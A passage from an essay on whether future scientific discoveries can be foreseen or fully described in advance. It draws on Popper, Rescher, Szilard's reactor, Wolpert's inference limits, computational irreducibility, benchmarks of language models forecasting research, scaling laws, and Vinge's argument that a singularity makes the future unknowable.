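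Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, made the first of these distinctions explicitly in 2012. He thought that predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery poses no difficulty in principle, but that predicting its content does. He also thought that we can foresee the questions of future science no better than the answers. People in antiquity knew swords well but could not have asked how well a sword conducts electricity, because they had no concept of conduction. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without learning our science from the basics.

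Rescher connected this to a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how sure we can be of it. We may be fairly sure that a tree is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and surer that it is between 15 and 35. Similarly, we can be confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, because that prediction includes so little detail about how.

### From one discovery to all of them

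Popper and MacIntyre did not discuss the singularity, so applying their arguments to it is an inference. A *complete description* of the advances that converge on the limit would set out every one of them now, in enough detail to carry it out. By MacIntyre's reasoning, whoever writes down any of these advances in such detail has invented it. Whoever wrote the complete description would therefore have nothing left to discover and, as far as knowledge goes, would already be at the limit.

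A partial description of future progress would bring its author part of the way to that progress. Suppose all the time between doublings in the speed explosion goes on design. A team that started with full designs for the first ten doublings could have the tenth machine at once, and would be a day and a half from the limit date instead of four years. If half of each wait goes on manufacturing, and the team can't skip any of the machines, the ten designs save only half the time. The limit date then moves from the end of year 4 to just after the end of year 2.

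It is unclear whether anyone could hold a complete description of an endless series of advances. If each design takes at least a minute to read, a reader who starts today will never finish, just as advances that each take some minimum time can't become infinite in number by a fixed date. To finish, the reader would have to speed up enough to keep the total reading time finite, or use a finite rule that describes the whole list. If physics allows only finitely many advances, this difficulty disappears, but then the series ends and nothing becomes infinite.

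Advances in knowledge also may not add up as numbers do. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought for a time that they nearly did, with later discoveries contributing less and less, like further decimal places of π. On that view, a description of the next century of science might be almost complete. Rescher rejected Peirce's view, arguing that new concepts keep overturning the framework in which people stated the old results. If he is right, a description that covers most of the time before the limit date could still miss nearly everything that matters.

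Rescher's doubts about finished science also apply to anyone who thinks they have the complete description. They might have no reason to expect anything new, but that wouldn't justify ruling it out, so they could reach the end of discovery without being able to tell.

### That, what, how, and the thing itself

We can know *that* an advance will come, *what* it will do, or *how* it works, and we can have the working *thing*. MacIntyre's example involves all four, and so do the next two cases.

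| | Wheel | Nuclear chain reaction | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | Transport will improve | Someone will tap the energy of the atom | Someone will settle it |
| What | Heavy loads will roll | A reaction will keep itself going and release energy | It will turn out to be true |
| How | Rim, hub and axle | Uranium and graphite, pure enough, in the right arrangement | The proof |
| Thing | A wheel | The Chicago reactor | The proof |

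A complete description of future progress would already be progress in knowledge, because anyone who could fully explain how a future invention works would already have made the discovery. Forecasting that the invention will come, or what it will do, doesn't require that discovery. A description of a wheel can't carry a load, however, so the equipment would still have to be built.

The boundary between the last two rows is slightly blurred. *The structure of invention* (2007), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, describes the creation of radically new technologies as "part-conceptual, and part-experimental". If experiments supply part of the knowledge, someone may have to build things to complete the description.

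### Szilard's chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London on 12 September 1933. According to Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction*, he was waiting to cross a street, angry that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, would not take nuclear power seriously. Szilard reasoned that a reaction set off by a neutron could keep itself going if it released more neutrons. He applied for a patent on 4 July 1934. The application covered explosions and the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which the reaction sustains itself, according to Leo Szilard Online's *Invention and Discovery*.

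Szilard therefore knew what the invention would do and the principle behind it, but he didn't yet know how to make it work. One reaction he proposed passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium. It required a second type of neutron with twice the usual mass, and no such stable particle exists. He still needed to learn that neutrons can split uranium. In December 1938, after years of failed experiments with other elements, he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium splits.

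Physicists soon worked out the rest of the description. Adler and von Halban reported in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (May 1939) that splitting uranium frees enough neutrons to make a self-perpetuating chain seem possible. By February 1940, Szilard had written a paper on an arrangement of uranium inside graphite, which slows the neutrons down, and had asked the journal to hold it back. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first achieved the reaction in December 1942. For almost three years, then, physicists had a workable description of a reactor but had not built one. They still needed hundreds of tons of graphite much purer than industry normally made.

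Knowledge of how to build a reactor kept growing after the first one ran. *Neutronic reactor* (Fermi, 1955), the patent that Fermi and Szilard filed in December 1944, specifies rods of natural uranium in graphite and fixes their size, their spacing, the purity of both materials and the total mass. A few months before the filing, the first large production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, had shut itself down soon after reaching high power because it was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons extremely well. Nobody had measured that absorption before.

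The Hanford reactor makes a complete description of future technology seem even harder to get than Popper's argument suggests. A complete description of the reactor would have had to include the xenon, which physicists learned about by running the machine. If other technologies are like this, nobody could write full designs for the hundredth generation of a machine without first building many of the ninety-nine before it. By then, much of the progress in equipment would have happened too.

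### Proofs

Mathematics is the clearest example, because a complete description of a proof is already a proof, with nothing left to build. Before anyone has the proof, someone can forecast that it will appear, and can often say what it will prove.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple approximation. Everyone who cared about the problem therefore knew what a proof would establish. They disagreed about when it would come:

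- In an interview reposted as *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, the founders of the AI company Harmonic discussed AI and people solving the Riemann hypothesis by 2029.
- In early 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mocked the hype that AI would be "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026", as Skuse, in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports.
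- On the forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked about a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In late 2025 forecasters put the chance at 38%. On a related question, they expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059.
- In August 2026 Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution than before.

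On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Buzzard had named the right year while doubting it, and the Metaculus estimate was 33 years too late. None of these forecasts contained any part of the proof, and even a forecast of the exact day would not have needed to. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, forecasters had put 92% on the hypothesis being true if anyone settled it by 2100, and they were right without knowing how to prove it.

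Even Alpöge could not have described the proof long before it existed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof also shows that people can have a complete description without understanding it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Within a day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. But *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. It quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who complained that mathematics is about the question "why?"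 and that the proof doesn't answer it at all.

Mathematicians kept making progress on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis after they had the proof. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a team at Anthropic working with Claude took five days to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's draft guide, 265 pages long on 22 November, reduces the theorem to thirteen simpler hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Such gaps in understanding can close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker result a month earlier.

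MacIntyre's argument takes for granted that his speaker understood the wheel. A reader could learn from an archive of every future proof which of its theorems are true, but a reader who couldn't follow the proofs would still have most of the mathematics to learn. The thesis about the singularity therefore has to be about someone who both has the complete description and can follow it.

### Short rules for endless series

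A short rule can describe an endless series without listing its members. For every n, 4 − 4/2^n gives the year in which the nth doubling of the speed explosion ends. It may seem that such a rule already describes endless progress completely, and that someone who knows it is no nearer the limit than anyone else.

But the rule gives only the dates and the speeds. We can use it to work out when there will be a machine 1,024 times faster than today's, but it includes nothing that would help an engineer design that machine. Of the four things above, it covers *that* and *what* for infinitely many advances, but it doesn't cover *how* for any of them.

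Some short rules do pick out the *how*. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalizations takes some twenty lines. The phrase "the shortest Lean proof of that statement, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several" picks out exactly one text, because a proof exists. Anyone could have written that phrase before November 2026, but they couldn't have been sure that it picked out anything.

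Having the phrase did not give anyone the proof. In principle, they could have searched for it by checking every text in order of length. But if the shortest proof is about as long as the 76,000-line version, at 40 characters a line, it has about 3 million characters. With 100 possible characters at each position, there would be more than 10^6,000,000 texts to check.

A rule can determine an advance without describing it. To get a complete description, detailed enough to carry the advance out, someone has to work out which advance the rule determines. That work is research, even if a machine does it by following instructions, and the discovery happens when the work is done.

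### Designs that come before the tools

Engineers sometimes describe machines that nobody can yet build. K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls the systematic version of this *exploratory engineering*. The designer relies only on well-established physics, leaves wide margins for error, and accepts poor performance where this makes the design easier to analyse. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler used the method to design, with every atom in a planned position, gears, bearings and computers.

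Spaceflight is the best historical example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of rockets that burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen. His equation is

m₀/m₁ = e^(v/u),

where m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its propellant, m₁ the mass without it, v the change in speed and u the speed of the exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a v of about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for losses on the way up, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives a u of about 4.4. The ratio is then about 8.5, so a rocket with a single stage must consist of about 88% propellant. This was true of every such rocket that anyone would ever build, and Tsiolkovsky could show it 54 years before the first satellite.

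The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* includes a passage in which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke observes that distinguished scientists were still making fun of would-be astronauts long after pioneers such as Tsiolkovsky had worked out the principles. Those scientists could have learned much or all of how spaceflight would work, yet they were still wrong about whether it would happen.

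Exploratory engineering fits Popper's thesis well. It gives detailed and reliable knowledge of future machines, but the designer already has that knowledge today. Drexler's work shows how far know-how can precede the machine itself.

An exploratory design shows that at least one machine of a certain kind is possible, which sets a lower bound on what later engineers can do. It doesn't predict what they will build, because they will probably choose a different and better design. Exploratory design also can't use facts that nobody has discovered, so Szilard couldn't have designed a working reactor in 1934, however careful he was.

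Designs on paper are also hard to verify. A computer can check that a proof is complete, but the final check on a new type of machine is usually to build it. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the molecular assemblers Drexler proposed could not work, and the two never agreed.

### Discoveries made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) collects many such cases. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas catalogued parallel discoveries and inventions from 1420 to 1901, and asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46% believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16% three times or more. If several people independently reach the same result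 at the same time, it seems that anyone could have foreseen its content.

The most relevant of Kelly's cases is the *four-factor formula* for nuclear chain reactions, which six teams found during the Second World War while hiding their work from one another. The formula multiplies four quantities to give the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a very large reactor. If the answer is below 1, the reaction dies out. Three of the teams were American, and the others were French, German and Soviet. The historian Spencer Weart found that their equations differed in notation, in assumptions and in which factors they emphasized. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory, and only two made it part of their experiments.

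This is good evidence that the formula was within reach of the physics of the time, but it doesn't show that anybody could foresee its content without discovering it. An observer who knew the field could have predicted that somebody would soon find a way to calculate whether a reactor would run, but writing down the formula would have made that observer its seventh discoverer.

Kelly goes further and concludes that discoveries are inevitable. He relies partly on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied 1,546 cases and found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more independent finders follow a Poisson distribution. This is the pattern chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. The pattern supports Kelly's claim that it matters little who makes a discovery, but not his conclusion that someone was bound to make it. If each possible discovery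 had one finder on average, the same distribution would leave about 37% of them with no finder.

Recent cases are harder to interpret because researchers now hear about one another's work so quickly. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another million-dollar problem, about the equations for moving fluids. Hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had reported progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster also described his interactions with OpenAI, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the proof's origins and the company's denials. We can't count these as independent discoveries without knowing who had learned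 what from whom.

The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to achieve it. One in ten of those work out the details, and one in ten of those get a device to work for long. The figures are a guess, but the stages are close to the four things distinguished above. Kelly sensibly concludes that an idea becomes less predictable as it becomes more specific. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, for example, but not a coil of tungsten in an oval bulb.

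Simultaneous discovery is also evidence only about the next step. The six teams could all find the formula because they all started from the recent discovery of fission. Nothing similar would have helped physicists in 1939 foresee the content of physics a hundred discoveries later, as a complete description requires.

### Clarke's expected and unexpected inventions

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke divided inventions into the expected and the unexpected. Cars and flying machines were expected, and nuclear energy was not. Teleportation is also among the expected inventions, which shows that people can expect an invention for centuries without it ever arriving. Kelly, who drew up his own list for later decades, calls the criterion the "perplex the ancient" test. The test is whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would grasp the invention's basic function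 and workings or be completely baffled.

Kelly thinks people expect an invention when it resembles something they can already picture. They could picture a car as a carriage without a horse, but radar and quantum computers depend on things nobody can see. He predicts that the biggest surprises will keep coming from invisible forces.

The test combines what an invention does with how it works, which obscures what the lists show. One of Clarke's examples is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who held in the 1830s that astronomers would never learn what the stars are made of. Within decades they were doing so with the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours. Clarke excuses Comte on the grounds that nobody could have imagined such an instrument. But Comte had to imagine what it would do in order to declare that impossible. He didn't know how it could be done, and wrongly concluded that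 it never would be.

Kelly makes a similar mistake about fission. He writes that before 1939 even scientists would have thought it absurd to release the energy of thousands of tons of coal by banging two pieces of metal together. They might well have found the method absurd, but the idea of an atomic explosion was familiar long before anyone knew how to produce one. H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and Szilard had applied for a patent on nuclear explosions in 1934.

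Some inventions do things that people in earlier times had no concept of. A quantum error-correcting code protects a kind of information that nobody in 1800 knew about, so nobody then could have wished for one. Similarly, mathematicians in 1700 could ask how the primes are distributed, but they could not have forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about a function they had not yet studied the way Riemann did. In such cases, MacIntyre's argument also applies to what the invention does, because anyone who could say exactly what it does would already have the new concept. A forecaster can only predict something vaguer, such as that mathematicians will learn more about primes.

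This probably matters more the further ahead we look. Most people can describe what they want from the next generation of computers. If each generation brings new concepts, we should be able to state the purpose of a shrinking proportion of later advances, and towards the limit that proportion may be close to zero.

### The version of the thesis that survives

The defensible version of the thesis is that anyone who has and understands a complete description of every later advance has nothing left to discover, though they may still have a great deal to build. This does not show that nobody could ever have such a description. If a far more capable mind wrote one and shared it, that mind would have made the discoveries and its readers would be learning them.

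Even if the thesis is true, people could still predict a limit date. They could know the date, and how fast computers would be a week before it, without knowing how any of those computers work. The thesis also doesn't imply that progress has a limit, since it would be equally true of discoveries that came once a century.

How much work remains after an advance has been completely described depends on the kind of advance. A complete description of a proof is the proof itself. A design for a reactor or chip factory may still leave years of work, some of which will correct the design. Software is much closer to proofs. Anyone with a complete list of the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and computers able to run it, has the model, while someone with only a description of how to train it still has to do the training. Ord expects changes to software to be the fastest form of recursive self-improvement,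 so the part of an intelligence explosion with the shortest generation times would also have the smallest difference between describing an advance completely and having it.

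## Whether future discoveries could be computed before they are made

A complete description of future software would be almost as useful as the software itself, so it matters whether a computer could produce one in advance. Popper thought logic rules this out for any computer that is part of the history it predicts. His argument holds for some questions a machine can face about itself, but few scientific questions are of that type. The main obstacle to predicting the answers to the others is the amount of computation and experiment required, and a machine that did all that work would be doing the research early.

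### Popper's argument about calculating machines

Popper first published the argument in a two-part 1950 paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. He was arguing against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intellect that knows the exact state of the universe and calculates its whole future. Popper replaced this intellect with a calculating machine inside the universe, and argued that no such machine could predict all its own future results. According to Takács's article on free will, Popper derived the argument from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel had used a statement that refers to itself to show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided.

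A machine can be unable to predict an event that depends on its own prediction. For example, a machine has to print "on" or "off" at 11 o'clock to forecast whether its lamp will be on at noon, but its builder has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever it prints. Either forecast will be wrong.

- If the machine prints "on", the lamp is off at noon and the forecast is wrong.
- If it prints "off", the lamp is on at noon and the forecast is wrong.
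- If it is still calculating at noon, it has made no forecast.

A faster processor or a better program wouldn't help, because the wiring makes every possible answer wrong. Logicians call such constructions *diagonal*, after a proof by Georg Cantor that changes each entry on the diagonal of a table. But an outside observer who reads the printout can easily predict what the lamp will do, as long as the machine doesn't react to the observer's prediction.

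Popper put more weight on timing. A calculator that tries to predict in full detail what it will have calculated by tomorrow has to do the same calculations, so it gets the results no earlier. He treated a whole society of scientists and machines as one predictor, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge by scientific methods. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) stresses that the claim concerns complete prediction "from within the world". The biologist John Maynard Smith calls the argument reasonable in *The Open Universe*, his London Review of Books review of the book in which Popper developed it.

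However, the argument from timing does not rule out shortcuts. A calculator that will spend tomorrow adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, can compute the total today with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Popper must therefore also assume that no such shortcuts exist for much of what science will find. The lamp machine example works without this assumption, but only because the machine's builder designed it to falsify forecasts.

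### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit on every device that predicts, observes or remembers. He describes a device by how someone sets it up and by the yes-or-no conclusion it then reaches. The device can *infer* a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does it have this value?", some way of setting up the device guarantees the right conclusion. For every device, there is a quantity with just two possible values that it can't infer. One such quantity is "no" whenever the device concludes "yes", and "yes" whenever it concludes "no". To infer that quantity, the device would have to reach the opposite of its own conclusion.

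Wolpert also gives a physical example, set in a universe with deterministic, classical laws. Wolpert uses H for the set of all states the universe could be in at one o'clock if a certain computer's display showed "yes" at noon. The computer is asked at noon whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If the display shows "yes", the universe will be in H, so the right answer was "no". If the display shows "no", the universe will be outside H, so the right answer was "yes".

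This result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit to the computer's power. It holds even if a programmer has typed in the correct answer beforehand, because displaying that answer would make it wrong.

Nothing similar affects an ordinary question such as whether the sky will be clear at noon. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later version of the theory, uses this example. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, there is a device that can infer it, and says that his limits are often irrelevant because we rarely care about arbitrary quantities. The theorem rules out one infallible predictor of everything, but it doesn't make any particular discovery impossible to predict.

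Prediction can also fail when two machines predict each other. Suppose two laboratories each own a machine that predicts the other machine's answers. One laboratory sets its machine to give the same answer it predicts for the other, and the second sets its machine to give the opposite of the answer it predicts. At least one prediction must be wrong, however good the machines are.

People can react to a forecast without making it false. Suppose 900 people would normally go to a beach, but one stays away for every two people in the published forecast. If the forecast is x, 900 − x/2 people come, so a forecast of 600 is correct. Wolpert criticizes an earlier argument for overlooking this possibility, since control engineers routinely allow for the effects of their own predictions. The lamp machine is different because every answer causes behaviour that contradicts it.

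Forecasts don't change the facts of mathematics or nature. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone predicts about it. The diagonal arguments therefore apply mainly to predictions of who will discover what and when, because researchers read forecasts and change their plans.

### Processes with no known shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than it takes to run the process. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change at each step according to a fixed rule. In Rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Both patterns below start from a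 single 1 in a row of 0s.

| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

A shortcut gives the state of any cell in Rule 90 without running the automaton. At each step, every second cell is 0. If the others are numbered from 0 at the left-hand edge, cell k at step n is 1 exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. For any cell at step one million, this takes at most twenty comparisons, while running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

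Nobody knew of a comparable formula for Rule 30 in 2019, when Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth value in its middle column always takes effort at least proportional to n. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks random. One simple regularity is that close to half the values in the long stretches people have computed are 1s.

Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists, but the *time hierarchy theorem* of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965) proves that some problems are irreducible in this sense. For example, a program can solve some yes-or-no problems in a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in a number proportional to n². The proof is another diagonal argument. It uses the task of running any given program on its own text until the time limit and giving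 the opposite of its answer. No program can do this within the limit, because when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

The problems in this proof are artificial, and the theorem doesn't cover Rule 30, the weather or scientific research. Stronger evidence exists for another automaton, Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that if many parallel processors could drastically speed up its prediction, they could do the same for every problem that a single computer can solve efficiently. Computer scientists doubt that such a universal speed-up exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

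Wolfram goes further and proposes that almost all natural processes that aren't obviously simple are computations of equal complexity, which would make irreducibility common. This is also a conjecture, and much of science consists of shortcuts, such as the calculations that predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Even if the history of research is irreducible, a computer may be able to find its results without simulating it. Mathematicians have spent more than 160 years on the Riemann hypothesis, and simulating all their conversations and wrong turns would take an enormous amount of computation. But a machine could find a proof by a different and much shorter route.

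### A faster predictor in the same civilization

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a computation, but a faster computer can finish those steps sooner. A fast computer can run Rule 30 to step one million long before a slow one gets there, and so predict what the slow one will display. Similarly, a fast enough machine outside the research process might be able to forecast next year's science.

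Logic doesn't rule out forecasting a civilization's discoveries if nobody in it ever learns the forecast, as when observers on a distant planet forecast ours without telling us. But a forecasting machine that people build and consult is part of their civilization. Suppose it starts on 1 January and takes a month to forecast the year's science in full detail, with all the proofs, data and designs. By the end of January, the machine has done a year's research and its owners have the results. Any dates in the forecast are now wrong, because the discoveries due in October have already been made. If the owners keep the forecast secret, the dates may still hold for everyone else, but the owners already have the discoveries.

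Successfully predicting discoveries therefore speeds up science. If people keep using the machine, science advances at twelve times its former pace. If each forecast also halves the time the next one takes, the forecasts take 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... months, and the process has a limit date two months after it starts. By Ord's theorem, there is no such limit date if every forecast must take at least some fixed minimum time.

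Some discoveries may well require experiments. A machine can work out what follows from the facts it has, but someone may still have to measure other facts, such as how strongly the xenon in the Hanford reactor absorbed neutrons.

Popper also raised an objection that applies even to a predictor outside the process. As the London Review of Books reports, a vanishingly small difference in starting conditions can lead to an indefinitely large difference in the result. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only twenty days. The only practical way to learn the outcome of some experiments will be to run them.

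### How well models forecast research results

Much less detailed forecasts of research are already possible, and several groups have measured how well language models make them. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced an early test, BrainBench. Each question gives two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one real and one with an altered result (*Beyond Human-Like Processing*, 2024). Human experts picked the version they thought was real. For a language model, the researchers counted the version whose text the model predicted better as its choice.

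The models did better than the neuroscientists, with an average accuracy of about 81% compared with about 63% in the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published later in 2024. For both groups, answers given with more confidence were more often right.

People had already chosen the question, run the study and written up the two possible results, so the models only had to choose between them. That choice supplies at most one bit of information, while a complete paper contains tens of thousands. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* also found that models trained on text in reverse order did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models learn patterns in general, whether or not the patterns look like human language. The results of neuroscience experiments evidently follow patterns that a model can learn from earlier papers, but learning them may involve little understanding of the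 brain.

Models do worse on the harder questions in *SciPredict* (2026), a set of 405 tasks based on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Their accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts. But the experts could tell which outcomes were predictable, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered impossible to predict without running them to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of their stated confidence, so a laboratory could use the experts' predictions to skip some experiments but would not know which of the models' predictions to trust.

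Experiments in AI research test more directly whether forecasting can speed up recursive self-improvement. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight standard machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted each new score from the program, its existing score and the proposed change, without seeing any results. Excluding failures left 269 changes to compare.

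The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues note that in social science, language models tend instead to overestimate the effects of experiments. The quality of the predictions also varied greatly by task. The same model reached an R² of 0.94 for classifying abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

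Even such imperfect forecasts could save a lot of work. Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model in which the idea a forecaster ranks first improves on the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. For Opus 5.5, this fraction is 70%. A laboratory with twelve ideas could then test only the top-ranked one and expect 70% of the gain from testing all twelve.

This is probably too optimistic for real research, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. A laboratory would choose among ideas all meant to help, which are likely to be harder to tell apart. The forecasts also took computation, and Opus 5.5's R² fell from 0.49 to 0.35 when it used its lowest level of reasoning instead of its highest. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them.

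### How well models choose what to research

A forecaster of next year's science would also need to know which ideas researchers will have. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models a collection of papers ending in 2025 and compared the models' research proposals with 2026 papers in the same fields. Across four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals, the models often proposed the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

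This agrees with Rescher's view that the content of a discovery is harder to predict than the fact that one will come. The models could often predict what researchers would work on, but seldom how they would do it. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not usually better ideas that the field had missed.

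*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the ability to judge research proposals rather than write them. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

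The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the other models' results were consistent with guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the experts had been told not to do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so this kind of judgment does not seem to have kept pace with the models' other abilities.

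However, the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which are better. The experts found the task hard. Baig and colleagues report that before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, the experts agreed with one another on proposals for the same question only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

Models seem to do better when research results can be clearly scored. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of competing ideas with known winners from public rankings of AI methods. After training on such pairs, small models with 8 billion parameters picked winners better than the leading general-purpose models did. The poor results on safety proposals may therefore partly reflect a lack of outcomes to learn from. The same lack will affect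 forecasts of any research unlike what has come before.

### What scaling laws predict

Forecasts can reach much further if they leave out the discoveries. The best examples in AI are *scaling laws*, which relate a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, to the resources used in training. A common form is

L = aC^(−b) + c,

where L is the loss, C the computing power used in training, and a, b and c constants that researchers fit to smaller models. The constant c is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a b of about 0.05 with no allowance for c, so ten times the computing power reduced the loss by about 11%. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported having predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

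OpenAI made that prediction without knowing what GPT-4 would learn. The loss is an average over a huge number of guesses about the next piece of text, so many different combinations of skills can produce the same value. The company's report also describes a task in which models judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of its result. GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly, even though earlier models had done worse at the task as they got larger, and anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

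A skill can also appear suddenly even though the ability behind it improves smoothly. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If its chance of success at each step is 50%, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If that chance rises to 90%, it completes the task about 35% of the time. A researcher who knew the task had ten steps and tracked success at each one could predict the improvement. But researchers can't tell from the loss alone which tasks depend on which abilities, and they can't track success on a task nobody has thought of yet.

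Scaling laws also assume that the training method stays much the same. The loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen far faster since early 2026 than it did before, and a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have missed the change.

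## Whether the future is unknowable once superhuman minds drive it

Forecasters who extend a scaling law go wrong when researchers change their methods, but they can fit a new curve afterwards. Vinge expected forecasting to fail permanently once machines became smarter than any human. He told an interviewer in the mid-1990s that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", and gave this as his reason for calling the event a singularity (Kelly, 2010, *Singular Visionary*).

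### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge argued mostly by analogy. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 interview in Lightspeed, he imagined bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. Twain would catch up in a day or two if someone explained our world to him, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would put us in the goldfish's position.

Mark Twain could not have predicted our world any more than a goldfish could, but he could have understood it if he had been brought here. Vinge's claim goes further than the usual complaint that forecasts fail, because if he is right, we could not understand even a full report from the future.

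His case needs three premises:

1. Minds far more capable than any human mind will come to direct events.
2. A lesser mind cannot model a greater one.
3. Nobody can know anything about events without modelling the minds that direct them.

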